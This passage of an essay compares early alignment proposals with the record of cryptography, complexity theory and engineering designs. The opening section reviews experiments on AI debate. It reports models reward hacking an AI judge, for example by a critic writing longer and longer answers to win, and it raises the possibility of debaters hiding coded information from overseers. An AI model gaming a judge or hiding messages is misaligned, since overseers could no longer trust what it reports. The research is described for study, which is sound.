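None of these theorems shows that training produces good debaters or that people are good judges. Early experiments on these questions gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys them and reports that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question without one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates makes their judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt found no significant gain.

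Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, before and after reading a debate. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not improve it. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%.

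The improvement is real evidence for debate, but random guessing would have scored about 50%. The theorems assume a judge who is right about every simple question that ends a debate. The experiment didn't directly test that assumption, since people judged a whole debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, rather than one narrow point such as a version number. Even so, 57.6% is far below the accuracy anyone would want when supervising a superintelligence.

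Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge* that debate beat a single adviser only if the judge was already capable enough. This weakens the case for debate, which is meant to help weak judges supervise strong systems.

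The most encouraging result comes from training. When developers reward a model for pleasing an AI judge, the model often learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether debate reduces this exploitation, using mathematics problems with known answers. With a single model, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers soon peaked, then fell. Accuracy peaked higher and stayed high for much longer when two models debated. However, the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's statements. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers.

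In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They report that the incentives can go wrong even when the rewards closely follow the theory. Together, the experiments make it more likely that debate will be a useful training method, but they don't show that trained debaters behave like the ones in the theorems.

### What no theorem has removed

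Every version of the theory assumes that the human judge answers correctly, or at least makes errors that average out with more evidence. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't remove biases that people share. If people tend to believe good news about new safety methods, a judge who read every step of an argument could still accept a bad method, and choosing which steps to read more quickly wouldn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem. Another unsolved problem is that debaters might hide information in the way they break up a claim, much as the reporters in ELK could hide a code in their wording.

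The theorems also apply only when there is an argument that people can follow, at least one step at a time. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in a claim even though they couldn't write a proof that a layperson could check. A model may likewise have learned from millions of examples that a plan is dangerous, but be unable to produce such an argument. Debate then can't bring out what the model has learned, which is the problem ELK was meant to solve.

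Training remains the largest gap. The 2025 proof constructs its estimator through repeated corrections, each of which compares the estimator's probabilities with the truth. Nobody can run this procedure on a hard question, because the truth is what they are trying to find out. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists but, like the proof about √2^√2, doesn't provide one. Li and colleagues do better here because their critic follows explicit instructions. But the prover still has to learn honesty from its rewards, and proving which strategy is best doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

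The theorems also don't cover what a model does when it isn't debating. A system could argue honestly because honesty wins debates, then behave differently when it is doing a task without an opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see debate as one component of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They say the existing sketch of such a case "has a lot more holes to fill". The 2018 warning that training could be unsafe, even if the final strategies are aligned, still applies to every version of debate since.

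## How have early proposals fared in cryptography and complexity theory?

Cryptography has dozens of proposals whose outcomes are known, whereas debate is a single proposal that is still unresolved. Cryptographers publish their designs, rivals try to break them, and a successful attack usually settles whether a design is secure, because anyone can run it.

Researchers in both fields have learned to ignore a designer's own confidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Schneier's Law*, observes that beginners and leading experts alike can easily design a cipher that they can't break themselves. It is much harder to design one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and he thinks only that analysis can show that a designer has succeeded. Charles Babbage complained about the same overconfidence in 1864. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote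 the email encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann invented what he thought was a brilliant cipher, but years later he found it in textbooks as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking.

A designer's failure to break her own cipher is therefore very weak evidence that it is secure, since she might well fail to break a bad one. A first review by professionals isn't much stronger evidence. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and they broke the new version in two days. After a few more rounds, breaking the cipher might have taken a month, and most reviewers would never have spent that long on it.

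### Sixty-nine entries

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted replacements ready in advance, so it held a competition for "post-quantum" methods. In 2017 it posted 69 complete entries.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many entries in a NIST cryptography competition had been broken by November 2023. He called an entry broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with 2^128 possible keys. Bernstein had his own entries in the competition and is a persistent critic of NIST, but his list of attacks is public and easy to check.

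| Group | Entries | Broken by November 2023 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Entries that nobody broke in the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Entries that NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Each entry was more than a sketch because it specified its algorithms exactly, and professional cryptographers had designed most of them. Even so, *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that attackers had found problems with eight by the end of 2017, some within days of publication. For one signature scheme, attackers could forge a signature in under a second. Attacks on at least 20 of the 33 broken entries were fast enough to carry out. One of the others missed the target by a factor of only about 2^7, and an attack on it would still take far too much computation to be practical.

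The second row is the most useful for judging sketches. Its entries had survived about a year of public attack by specialists, but a quarter of them still failed within the next five years. Bernstein counts only known failures, so the true rates could be higher.

In the third row, NIST's experts seem to have done worse than chance. They chose 10 of the 12 entries that later failed, and only 18 of the 36 that didn't. Bernstein calculates that someone picking at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs over safe ones, or that its choices attracted more attackers. But his calculation treats each failure as independent, and he points out that four related entries failed at the same time. Counting those four as one lowers the failure rate among NIST's choices to 28% (7 of 25), compared with 10% (2 of 20) among the entries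 it rejected. That gap could easily be luck. Still, the results show no sign that expert judgment helped beyond removing the entries that attackers had already broken.

The most embarrassing failure was SIKE, whose central idea dates from 2011. Two people each take a secret walk through a huge network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves. They tell each other where they ended up, along with a few extra points that let them compute a shared secret. The designers had to assume that the extra points would not help an attacker. In 2022 NIST selected SIKE for the fourth round, and a few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the extra points to recover a secret key in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Their attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Researchers had studied the scheme for more than a decade without connecting it to the theorem,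 probably because few people knew both subjects well.

AI systems have since begun to find attacks too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a newer candidate for post-quantum signatures. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack halves HAWK's key strength by using a flaw that years of expert review had missed. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with people mostly managing the project and checking the calculations. A design that survives this kind of search deserves more trust than one checked only by a few busy reviewers.

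### Computing on data nobody can read

A field can succeed even if many individual designs fail. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a computer could work on encrypted data without decrypting it. This would let a hospital send encrypted records to an outside company, which could analyse them and return an encrypted answer without learning anything about the patients. Cryptographers use the term *fully homomorphic encryption* for a method that allows any calculation on encrypted data.

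"On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms" (1978) proposed computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, and offered four sample schemes for simple calculations. Ernest Brickell and Yacov Yacobi broke all four in 1987. For three decades nobody knew whether a scheme could support arbitrary calculations. Craig Gentry constructed the first plausible one in 2009.

A simplified scheme, which Gentry and three colleagues published in 2010, shows the main difficulty using only whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit b, which is either 0 or 1, the user chooses a random number q and a small random number r, and calculates

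c = pq + 2r + b.

The user decrypts c by dividing it by p. The decrypted bit is 0 if the remainder is even and 1 if it is odd.

Suppose p is 1,001 (a real key would be far longer). One encryption of 1 is 7 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 7,014, and another is 5 × 1,001 + 8 + 1 = 5,014. A computer that doesn't know the key can multiply these to get 35,168,196. The user divides by 1,001, finds a remainder of 63 and reads the answer as 1, which is correct, since 1 × 1 = 1.

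But the remainders, or *noise*, have grown from 7 and 9 to 63. If the computer now multiplies the result by itself, the noise becomes 63² = 3,969, which is larger than the key. Dividing by 1,001 then leaves a remainder of 966, which the user reads as 0, the wrong answer.

Gentry reduced the noise without revealing the data. Decryption is a calculation, so a computer can perform it on encrypted data. The user gives the computer an encrypted copy of the key, which the computer uses to run decryption on a noisy encrypted bit. This produces a new encryption of the same bit, with noise that depends only on the decryption steps. So if a scheme can handle its own decryption plus one more operation, it can repeat the process and keep calculating indefinitely. Gentry also had to assume that it was safe to hand over an encrypted copy of the key.

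In 2009, Gentry's scheme for computing on encrypted data was a solution at level 2. He estimated that a Google search on encrypted keywords would take about a trillion times as much computing as an ordinary one, so a search that takes a tenth of a second would take about 3,000 years. By 2021, Axel Feldmann, Nikola Samardzic and colleagues put the slowdown for well-optimised software at between 10,000 and 100,000 times. The two figures describe different tasks, but at the later rate, a tenth-of-a-second computation would take about 17 minutes to three hours. Some limited calculations are now fast enough for ordinary products. Since 2024, iPhones have been able to look up an unknown caller in a company's database without revealing the number to the company.

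Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, took 31 years to get from the question to a construction, and another 15 to reach people's phones. The early schemes all failed, even though the goal was possible.

Even now the foundations of homomorphic encryption aren't entirely secure. Modern schemes rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography that its models had found. The company tried to make the attack practical and couldn't. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes a cryptographer at MIT who said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

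### Scrambled programs

Program obfuscation, scrambling that could defeat ARC's attempts to analyse a finished network, fared worse. Ideally, people could run the scrambled program but learn nothing from its code that they couldn't learn from its inputs and outputs.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that having the code reveals no more than running the program on chosen inputs. Their argument uses a program that contains a secret and prints it only when given a working copy of itself. Scrambled code still works, so anyone who has it can feed it to the program and get the secret, while someone who can only type in inputs has no copy to feed it.

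Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal, known as *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If someone scrambles one of two programs that have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which one it was. This turned out to be enough to build a great deal of other cryptography, although it sounds much less useful than the original goal.

Six researchers proposed the first candidate obfuscator in 2013. It relied on a new tool called a multilinear map, which nobody could prove secure by assuming that a familiar problem is hard. Within three years, attackers had broken several later candidates, and in 2017 others extended the attacks to the original for certain kinds of program. Attackers also broke some of the schemes that designers had patched in response. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an obfuscator whose security rests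 on four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years, though it remains far too slow to use.

Sahai co-authored the 2001 impossibility proof, the 2013 candidate, one of the 2016 attacks and the 2020 construction. An optimist in 2013 would have been right that obfuscation was possible but wrong about how to do it. By 2017 a critic could have listed many broken designs, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from them that the goal was unachievable. Both errors could have lasted much longer if nobody had replaced the impossible goal with an exact, achievable one.

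### When a correct proof misleads

Most modern schemes come with a security proof, typically a proof that nobody can break the scheme if some mathematical problem is hard. Such proofs can be almost empty. Bernstein points out that it is easy to prove a scheme is as secure as itself, which just hides the original problem under a new name. Proofs may well help, but he found little evidence on whether schemes with proofs actually fail less often.

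Many cryptographic proofs idealise the hash function, which turns any message into a short string of digits. They replace it with a *random oracle*, an imaginary box that gives a completely random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if the question comes up again. Real systems use an ordinary hash function instead, and their designers hope that the proof is still some evidence of security.

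Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that a security proof based on a random oracle may guarantee nothing once a real hash function replaces the oracle. They described schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version takes a secure signature scheme and adds a rule that reveals the secret key if the message is a short program that correctly predicts the hash function's outputs. A random oracle's outputs are truly random, so no such program exists and the scheme remains secure. With any real hash function, an attacker can submit the function's own code as the message and obtain the key.

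No sensible engineer would add that rule. The three authors disagreed about what followed from their result and wrote separate conclusions. For years, defenders of the idealisation could say that it had failed only for schemes built to make it fail.

A 2025 attack on a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986 weakened this defence. In many proof systems, a prover makes claims and a verifier replies with random challenges that the prover can't predict. Fiat and Shamir replaced each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can write the whole proof alone. Some blockchains use such proofs to check long calculations with little computation. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to make a well-known proof system of this type accept false claims, whichever hash function it uses. Roughly speaking, the attacker chooses a program that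 computes the hash function itself, and can then arrange for the challenges to fail to expose the false claim.

This time the attack used a contrived program, but the proof system was not contrived. Designers can defend against the attack by restricting which programs the system accepts, so it doesn't make every Fiat–Shamir proof worthless. The theorem people had relied on was correct throughout, but it didn't apply when the "random" challenges came from code an attacker could read.

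### An assumption that turned out to be false

Complexity theorists, who study how much work a problem requires, had a larger surprise in October 2026. One of their standard problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition names three of the variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try.

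In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n.

OpenAI's models proved this false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, their algorithm takes time that grows roughly as

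2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. It shrinks extremely slowly, however. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still about 0.97n for a million variables. Anthropic published its own refutation, and Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that its algorithm beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10000 variables. The result is decisive at level 2 and useless at level 3.

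Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis. An example is the theorem that if the hypothesis is true, finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network of n people takes time exponential in n. That theorem is still correct, but it is no longer a reason to think the friends problem is hard. The problem isn't necessarily easy, either. The new algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

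Simpler versions of the proof appeared within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. Experts had mostly believed the hypothesis for 27 years, even though a fairly simple refutation existed. This should encourage anyone who thinks alignment has an undiscovered solution, but it is also a reason to worry about plans that depend on a merely popular assumption.

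Older and more important assumptions are now in doubt too. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods and say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

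RSA dates from 1977, and cryptographers first proposed using elliptic curves in 1985. If these are the systems in question, the best people in the field attacked them for about four decades without finding the weaknesses. One of the four assumptions behind the 2020 obfuscator also concerns elliptic curves. If the weaknesses extend to the curves it uses, the obfuscator won't be secure, even though its security proof will still be correct.

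### What machine checking adds

Proofs have become much easier to trust. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved that equal spheres can't be packed more tightly than grocers stack oranges. The referees spent years on the proof and said they were 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project to write it out for proof-checking software, which took until 2014. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Yang Liang (2026), of the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the company had the proof on 18 October and a version in the proof checker Lean the next day.

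Lean checks every step of a proof, so a proof that passes has no gaps. This matters more as AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results on 6 October, many but not all with Lean versions. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

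People still have to check that the statement Lean verified matches the one in the paper, because the two can differ. For the exponential time hypothesis, the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but the bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. In December 2026 OpenAI used Lean to verify a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the accompanying papers go further and claim infinitely many counterexamples.

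Definitions can mislead as well. In Lean's standard library, any number divided by zero is zero, so a careless statement about fractions can be true for a reason its author never intended, and Lean will accept the proof.

Lean can't check a proof's assumptions against the world, which is its most important limit for anyone judging a safety argument. It would accept the proof that Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi's scheme is secure with a random oracle, because that proof is correct. It would also accept a proof that SIKE is secure if its underlying problem is hard, but checking that proof wouldn't reveal that the problem is easy. Similarly, Lean could catch a mistake in one of the debate theorems, but it couldn't detect a bias shared by human judges.

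### From ciphers to alignment

The competition's failure rates don't transfer directly to alignment, but they make it hard to justify much confidence in a short proposal. The 69 entries were complete designs for an exactly stated problem, mostly by professionals, and about half failed. An alignment sketch leaves out steps those designers had to fill in, and nobody has stated exactly what it is supposed to achieve.

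Cryptographers usually define security as a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to say which it was. The scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic resources can do noticeably better than guessing. No comparable game tests whether an AI system does what its developers intend. ARC's contest came close by asking for a reporter that answers honestly, but its attackers could only describe networks that might defeat a proposal. Castryck and Decru could demonstrate their attack by showing a secret key, but Soares and the researchers he criticised have been arguing since 2022 without either side being able to produce similar evidence.

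Precise definitions also helped the optimists in cryptography. Because Barak and colleagues had defined the first goal of obfuscation, they could prove it impossible and then look for a weaker goal that the proof didn't rule out. Showing that a vaguely defined kind of alignment is possible or impossible gives other researchers much less to work with.

The comparison with cryptography may be too harsh in one respect. A cipher has to withstand the cleverest attackers, who look for any flaw. A trained AI system may never look for the flaws in its alignment method and may have no reason to exploit them, so an imperfect method could work well enough. But the cryptographer's standard is the right one if training produces a system that tries to get around its overseers and is more capable than they are.

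Homomorphic encryption and obfuscation are encouraging examples of what a field can do with time. Both looked hopeless for years, and attacks broke their first designs. But I picked them because they succeeded, and cryptography has abandoned plenty of other ideas. They also took decades, and Yudkowsky doubts that alignment researchers will have that long.

Cryptographers could recover from their mistakes, too. NIST expected many entries in its competition to fail, and attackers broke most of the weak ones before anyone depended on them. When SIKE failed, NIST dropped it and still had other candidates. If an alignment method fails on a superintelligence, people might not be able to try another.

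## How have paper designs fared in engineering?

Engineers can sometimes work out what a machine could do long before anyone can build it. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, calls this *exploratory engineering*. The designer relies only on physics that experiments have confirmed, leaves large margins for error, and claims only that future engineers will be able to do at least this much, perhaps by quite different means. The design doesn't have to be one that anyone would want to build. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his explanation that the work resembles the first phase of ordinary design but has a different purpose.

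Drexler's favourite precedent is space flight. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his claim that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, used the method a century ago to show that rockets could leave the Earth. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed v that a rocket can reach:

v = u × ln R,

where u is the speed of the exhaust and R is the rocket's mass with full tanks divided by its mass with empty ones. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4, counting what gravity and air resistance use up. R therefore has to be about 8, which means that 88% of the rocket is fuel and oxygen. That leaves very little for the engine, the tanks and the cargo. But if the rocket has two stages and drops the first when it is empty, each stage needs a ratio of only about 2.8, so even a fairly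 clumsy design would do. Nobody could build one in 1903, and Sputnik didn't reach orbit until 1957, but the argument was sound all along.

### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler applied the same method to chemistry. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems* he described tiny machines that hold reactive molecules and press them into place, building diamond-like materials a few atoms at a time. He calculated that a factory of such machines could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

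One obvious problem is heat, which keeps molecules moving. The tip of a molecular arm typically wobbles by a distance of √(kT/s), where T is the temperature, s is the arm's stiffness and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. If a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip strays sideways by more than 0.15 nanometres, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, it would fail about once in 6 trillion attempts. If the real stiffness is a quarter of what the designer thought, the wobble doubles and the failure rate rises to about one in 4,000. Drexler therefore wants large margins, which protect a design against errors in numbers like this one but not against a step that the designer left out.

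Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry, thought Drexler had left out the chemistry. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* traces his involvement to public alarm, around 2000, about self-replicating machines that might consume everything. In a 2001 magazine article, Smalley argued that placing an atom requires controlling all the atoms around it, that there isn't room for so many mechanical fingers, and that the fingers would stick to the atoms they held. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his view that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world" alongside his remark, eleven months earlier, that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong.

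Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position and let them react, much as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips, and that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react the way you want. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the technology's risks, found little consensus on whether it was feasible. Drexler says that critics misread him and that he doesn't claim a universal assembler is possible. Critics had some reason to think he did, because in 1986 he wrote that assemblers would let people build almost anything the laws of nature allow.

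In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the argument. It accepted that Drexler's kind of calculation was possible, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such factories could carry out, or how fast, accurate and efficient they would be. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the models to reality. The committee didn't endorse Smalley's claim of impossibility, but its conclusion was still a problem for Drexler, because a lower bound is supposed to hold even when nobody can predict what engineers will eventually achieve.

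The experiments have now begun at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes its method. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In this method, the probe has a flat end, and upright molecules on the surface beneath it act as the tips. Each molecule can both image the probe and react with it. The team first used such molecules to remove hydrogen atoms from the probe.

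In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed carbon atoms in pairs at chosen spots. They switched off the voltage, pushed a molecule against the spot and pulled it away, and the motion alone broke one bond and made another. The first step worked in 184 of 197 attempts. They also drew an X out of nine pairs and built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps. Those steps succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so the chance of all four succeeding in a row is about 70%.

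Silicon without the protective layer of hydrogen was harder. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the molecule, mainly by swapping one germanium atom for carbon, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

Smalley was wrong if he meant that mechanical motion can never direct a chemical reaction between two chosen atoms, because one molecule with no extra fingers can do it. But these experiments take place in a vacuum, most of them at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and each molecule delivers its carbon only once. Even at 97% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is less than one in ten trillion, and a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a newsletter about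 cryonics, points out that Drexler never denied the need for error correction and much other engineering. That is fair, and Blue and colleagues have made a small start by removing stray silicon atoms. Still, the factory exists only on paper 34 years after *Nanosystems*. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*, Drexler told an audience that the time needed to get there was unknown.

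### Paper reactors

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of building the first nuclear submarine, had less patience with paper designs. In a 1953 memorandum he contrasted "academic" reactors with practical ones, in lists that Power Magazine reprints. An academic reactor is small, cheap, light and quick to build, and needs hardly any development. A practical reactor is large, heavy, expensive and behind schedule, and requires "an immense amount of development on apparently trivial items", such as corrosion. Designers can erase mistakes on paper but not in a reactor they have built.

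Rickover had his own delays and costs to defend, and his list of contrasts isn't data. He also knew that reactors that begin on paper can work, since his own submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy's second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, supports his argument better. Its reactor was cooled by liquid sodium, which carries heat very well and looked attractive in theory, but the steam plant leaked, and the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one after about two years.

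### How far early estimates fell short

Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, quantified this kind of complaint. At RAND, an American research institute, they collected confidential records from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants, most of which used some technology for the first time on a commercial scale. For 40 of the plants, they could compare the final cost with the firms' estimates during the project.

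| Estimate | Number of estimates | Average, as a share of actual cost | Range that estimators usually expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | 7 | 49% | 60–140% |
| Second | 18 | 62% | 70–130% |
| Third | 30 | 78% | 80–120% |
| Fourth | 27 | 83% | 90–110% |
| Last, with engineering complete | 24 | 93% | 95–105% |

Merrow and colleagues had already removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in what the owner wanted. Together these explained only about a quarter of the original shortfall, though people in the industry liked to blame them. The main problem was that nobody can price a part before knowing the plant will need it. As engineers fill in a design, they discover that it needs an extra cleaning step, or that a vessel requires a more expensive alloy. Such discoveries nearly always add to the cost, so the errors don't cancel out.

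Estimates were worse when more of the money was going into unproven technology, when impurities had caused trouble during development, when the plant had more linked steps, and when the firm had done little engineering or hadn't studied the site. These features, along with how complete the estimate was, accounted for 83% of the variation in the size of the error.

Under their formula, these features can more than double a plant's expected cost. Two plants might each have six steps, moderate trouble with impurities and an equally complete estimate of $100 million. If the first uses only proven technology and its engineering is finished, its expected cost is about $103 million. If the second has half its budget in new technology, a process still in the laboratory and hardly any work done on the site, its expected cost is about $219 million.

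Many plants also produced less than their designers had promised. Of the 43 with records, 22 failed to reach 85% of their planned output between the seventh and twelfth months, and nearly a quarter produced no more than half of it. Plants that handled solids did worse than those that handled liquids or gases, as did plants with more new steps and those that had run into trouble with waste. Size made no difference. The best single predictor was whether the equations for the flow of heat and materials came from earlier plants or from theory. Plants did much better when engineers had measured those flows elsewhere than when they had to calculate them.

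The sample isn't random. Firms chose which plants to offer, though RAND asked them not to pick any just because it had gone badly, and RAND deliberately sought out innovative plants. The sample includes only finished plants, so the worst ideas may be missing. Merrow and colleagues also tried many variables before settling on a formula, so it would probably fit a new set of plants less well.

These overruns weaken claims that a design is affordable, but not claims that it is possible, because a plant that costs twice its estimate has still been built. Someone who sketches a safe method of building AI and guesses that it will cost 10% more than the unsafe one is estimating as early as the first plant estimators did, before anyone has found the parts missing from the design.

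### Right forecast, wrong design

In October 1949, soon after the Soviet Union's first atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to launch an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it, largely on moral grounds, but thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A document from the same debate, included in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, gives the same odds and a probable minimum of three years.

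The committee wouldn't give odds for any particular design. It had good reason to separate a particular design's chances from the chance that some design would work. Suppose the only existing design has a 30% chance of working, and there is a 40% chance of finding another that works in time if it fails. The chance of success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, even though the existing design will probably fail.

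Bethe (1982), *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay written in 1954, describes how the favoured concept for the hydrogen bomb failed. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, during the war. The concept was Edward Teller's, and his group's calculations between 1944 and 1946 had been encouraging. No computer of the time could handle the whole problem, so physicists used simplified versions that omitted important factors. In 1950, after President Truman had ordered the work to go ahead, Stanislaw Ulam and a colleague checked part of the problem without a fast computer and found that the earlier calculations were wrong. Further work by Ulam and Enrico Fermi revealed more difficulties, and by the end of the year Teller was desperate.

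Between January and May 1951, Teller and Ulam came up with a different concept, and even the sceptics on the committee accepted it almost at once. The first full test succeeded on 1 November 1952, three years and two days after the committee's report.

As with program obfuscation, the critics were right that the early designs wouldn't work, but the goal was achievable, as the optimists had believed. Bethe had joined the work in 1950 hoping to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, and the failure of Teller's first concept didn't prove this.

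But Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that the grounds for optimism in 1949 had turned out to be "very shaky", and that nobody can plan for the kind of discovery Teller later made. In his essay he doubted that more work on the old concept would have led to the new one, since Ulam had found his part of it while working on something else. He wrote that such miracles happen, but "it would be folly to count on their occurrence". A failed sketch may therefore not bring anyone closer to a design that works.

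### Quantum computers

The theory of quantum computing included an exact condition that a machine would have to meet, and experimenters could eventually check whether one did. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1 but are very easily disturbed. Many physicists at first expected errors to ruin any long calculation. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) dates the first method for correcting such errors to 1995, and the threshold theorem to 1996. According to the theorem, a quantum calculation of any length can be as reliable as you like if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold.

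The basic method replaces each component with a group that fails only if at least two of its parts fail. If each part fails with probability p, the group fails with a probability of about cp², where c is the number of pairs whose failure can make the group fail. If c is 100, the threshold is 1%. Starting from an error rate of 0.1%, one round of grouping reduces it to 0.01%, a second to one in a million and a third to one in ten billion. But starting from 2%, the extra parts raise the error rate to 4% after one round and 16% after two.

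Squaring p gives the right risk only if the parts fail more or less independently. If a single cause can disable two parts at once, further rounds may not help. The proofs also assume that errors don't become more common as the machine grows.

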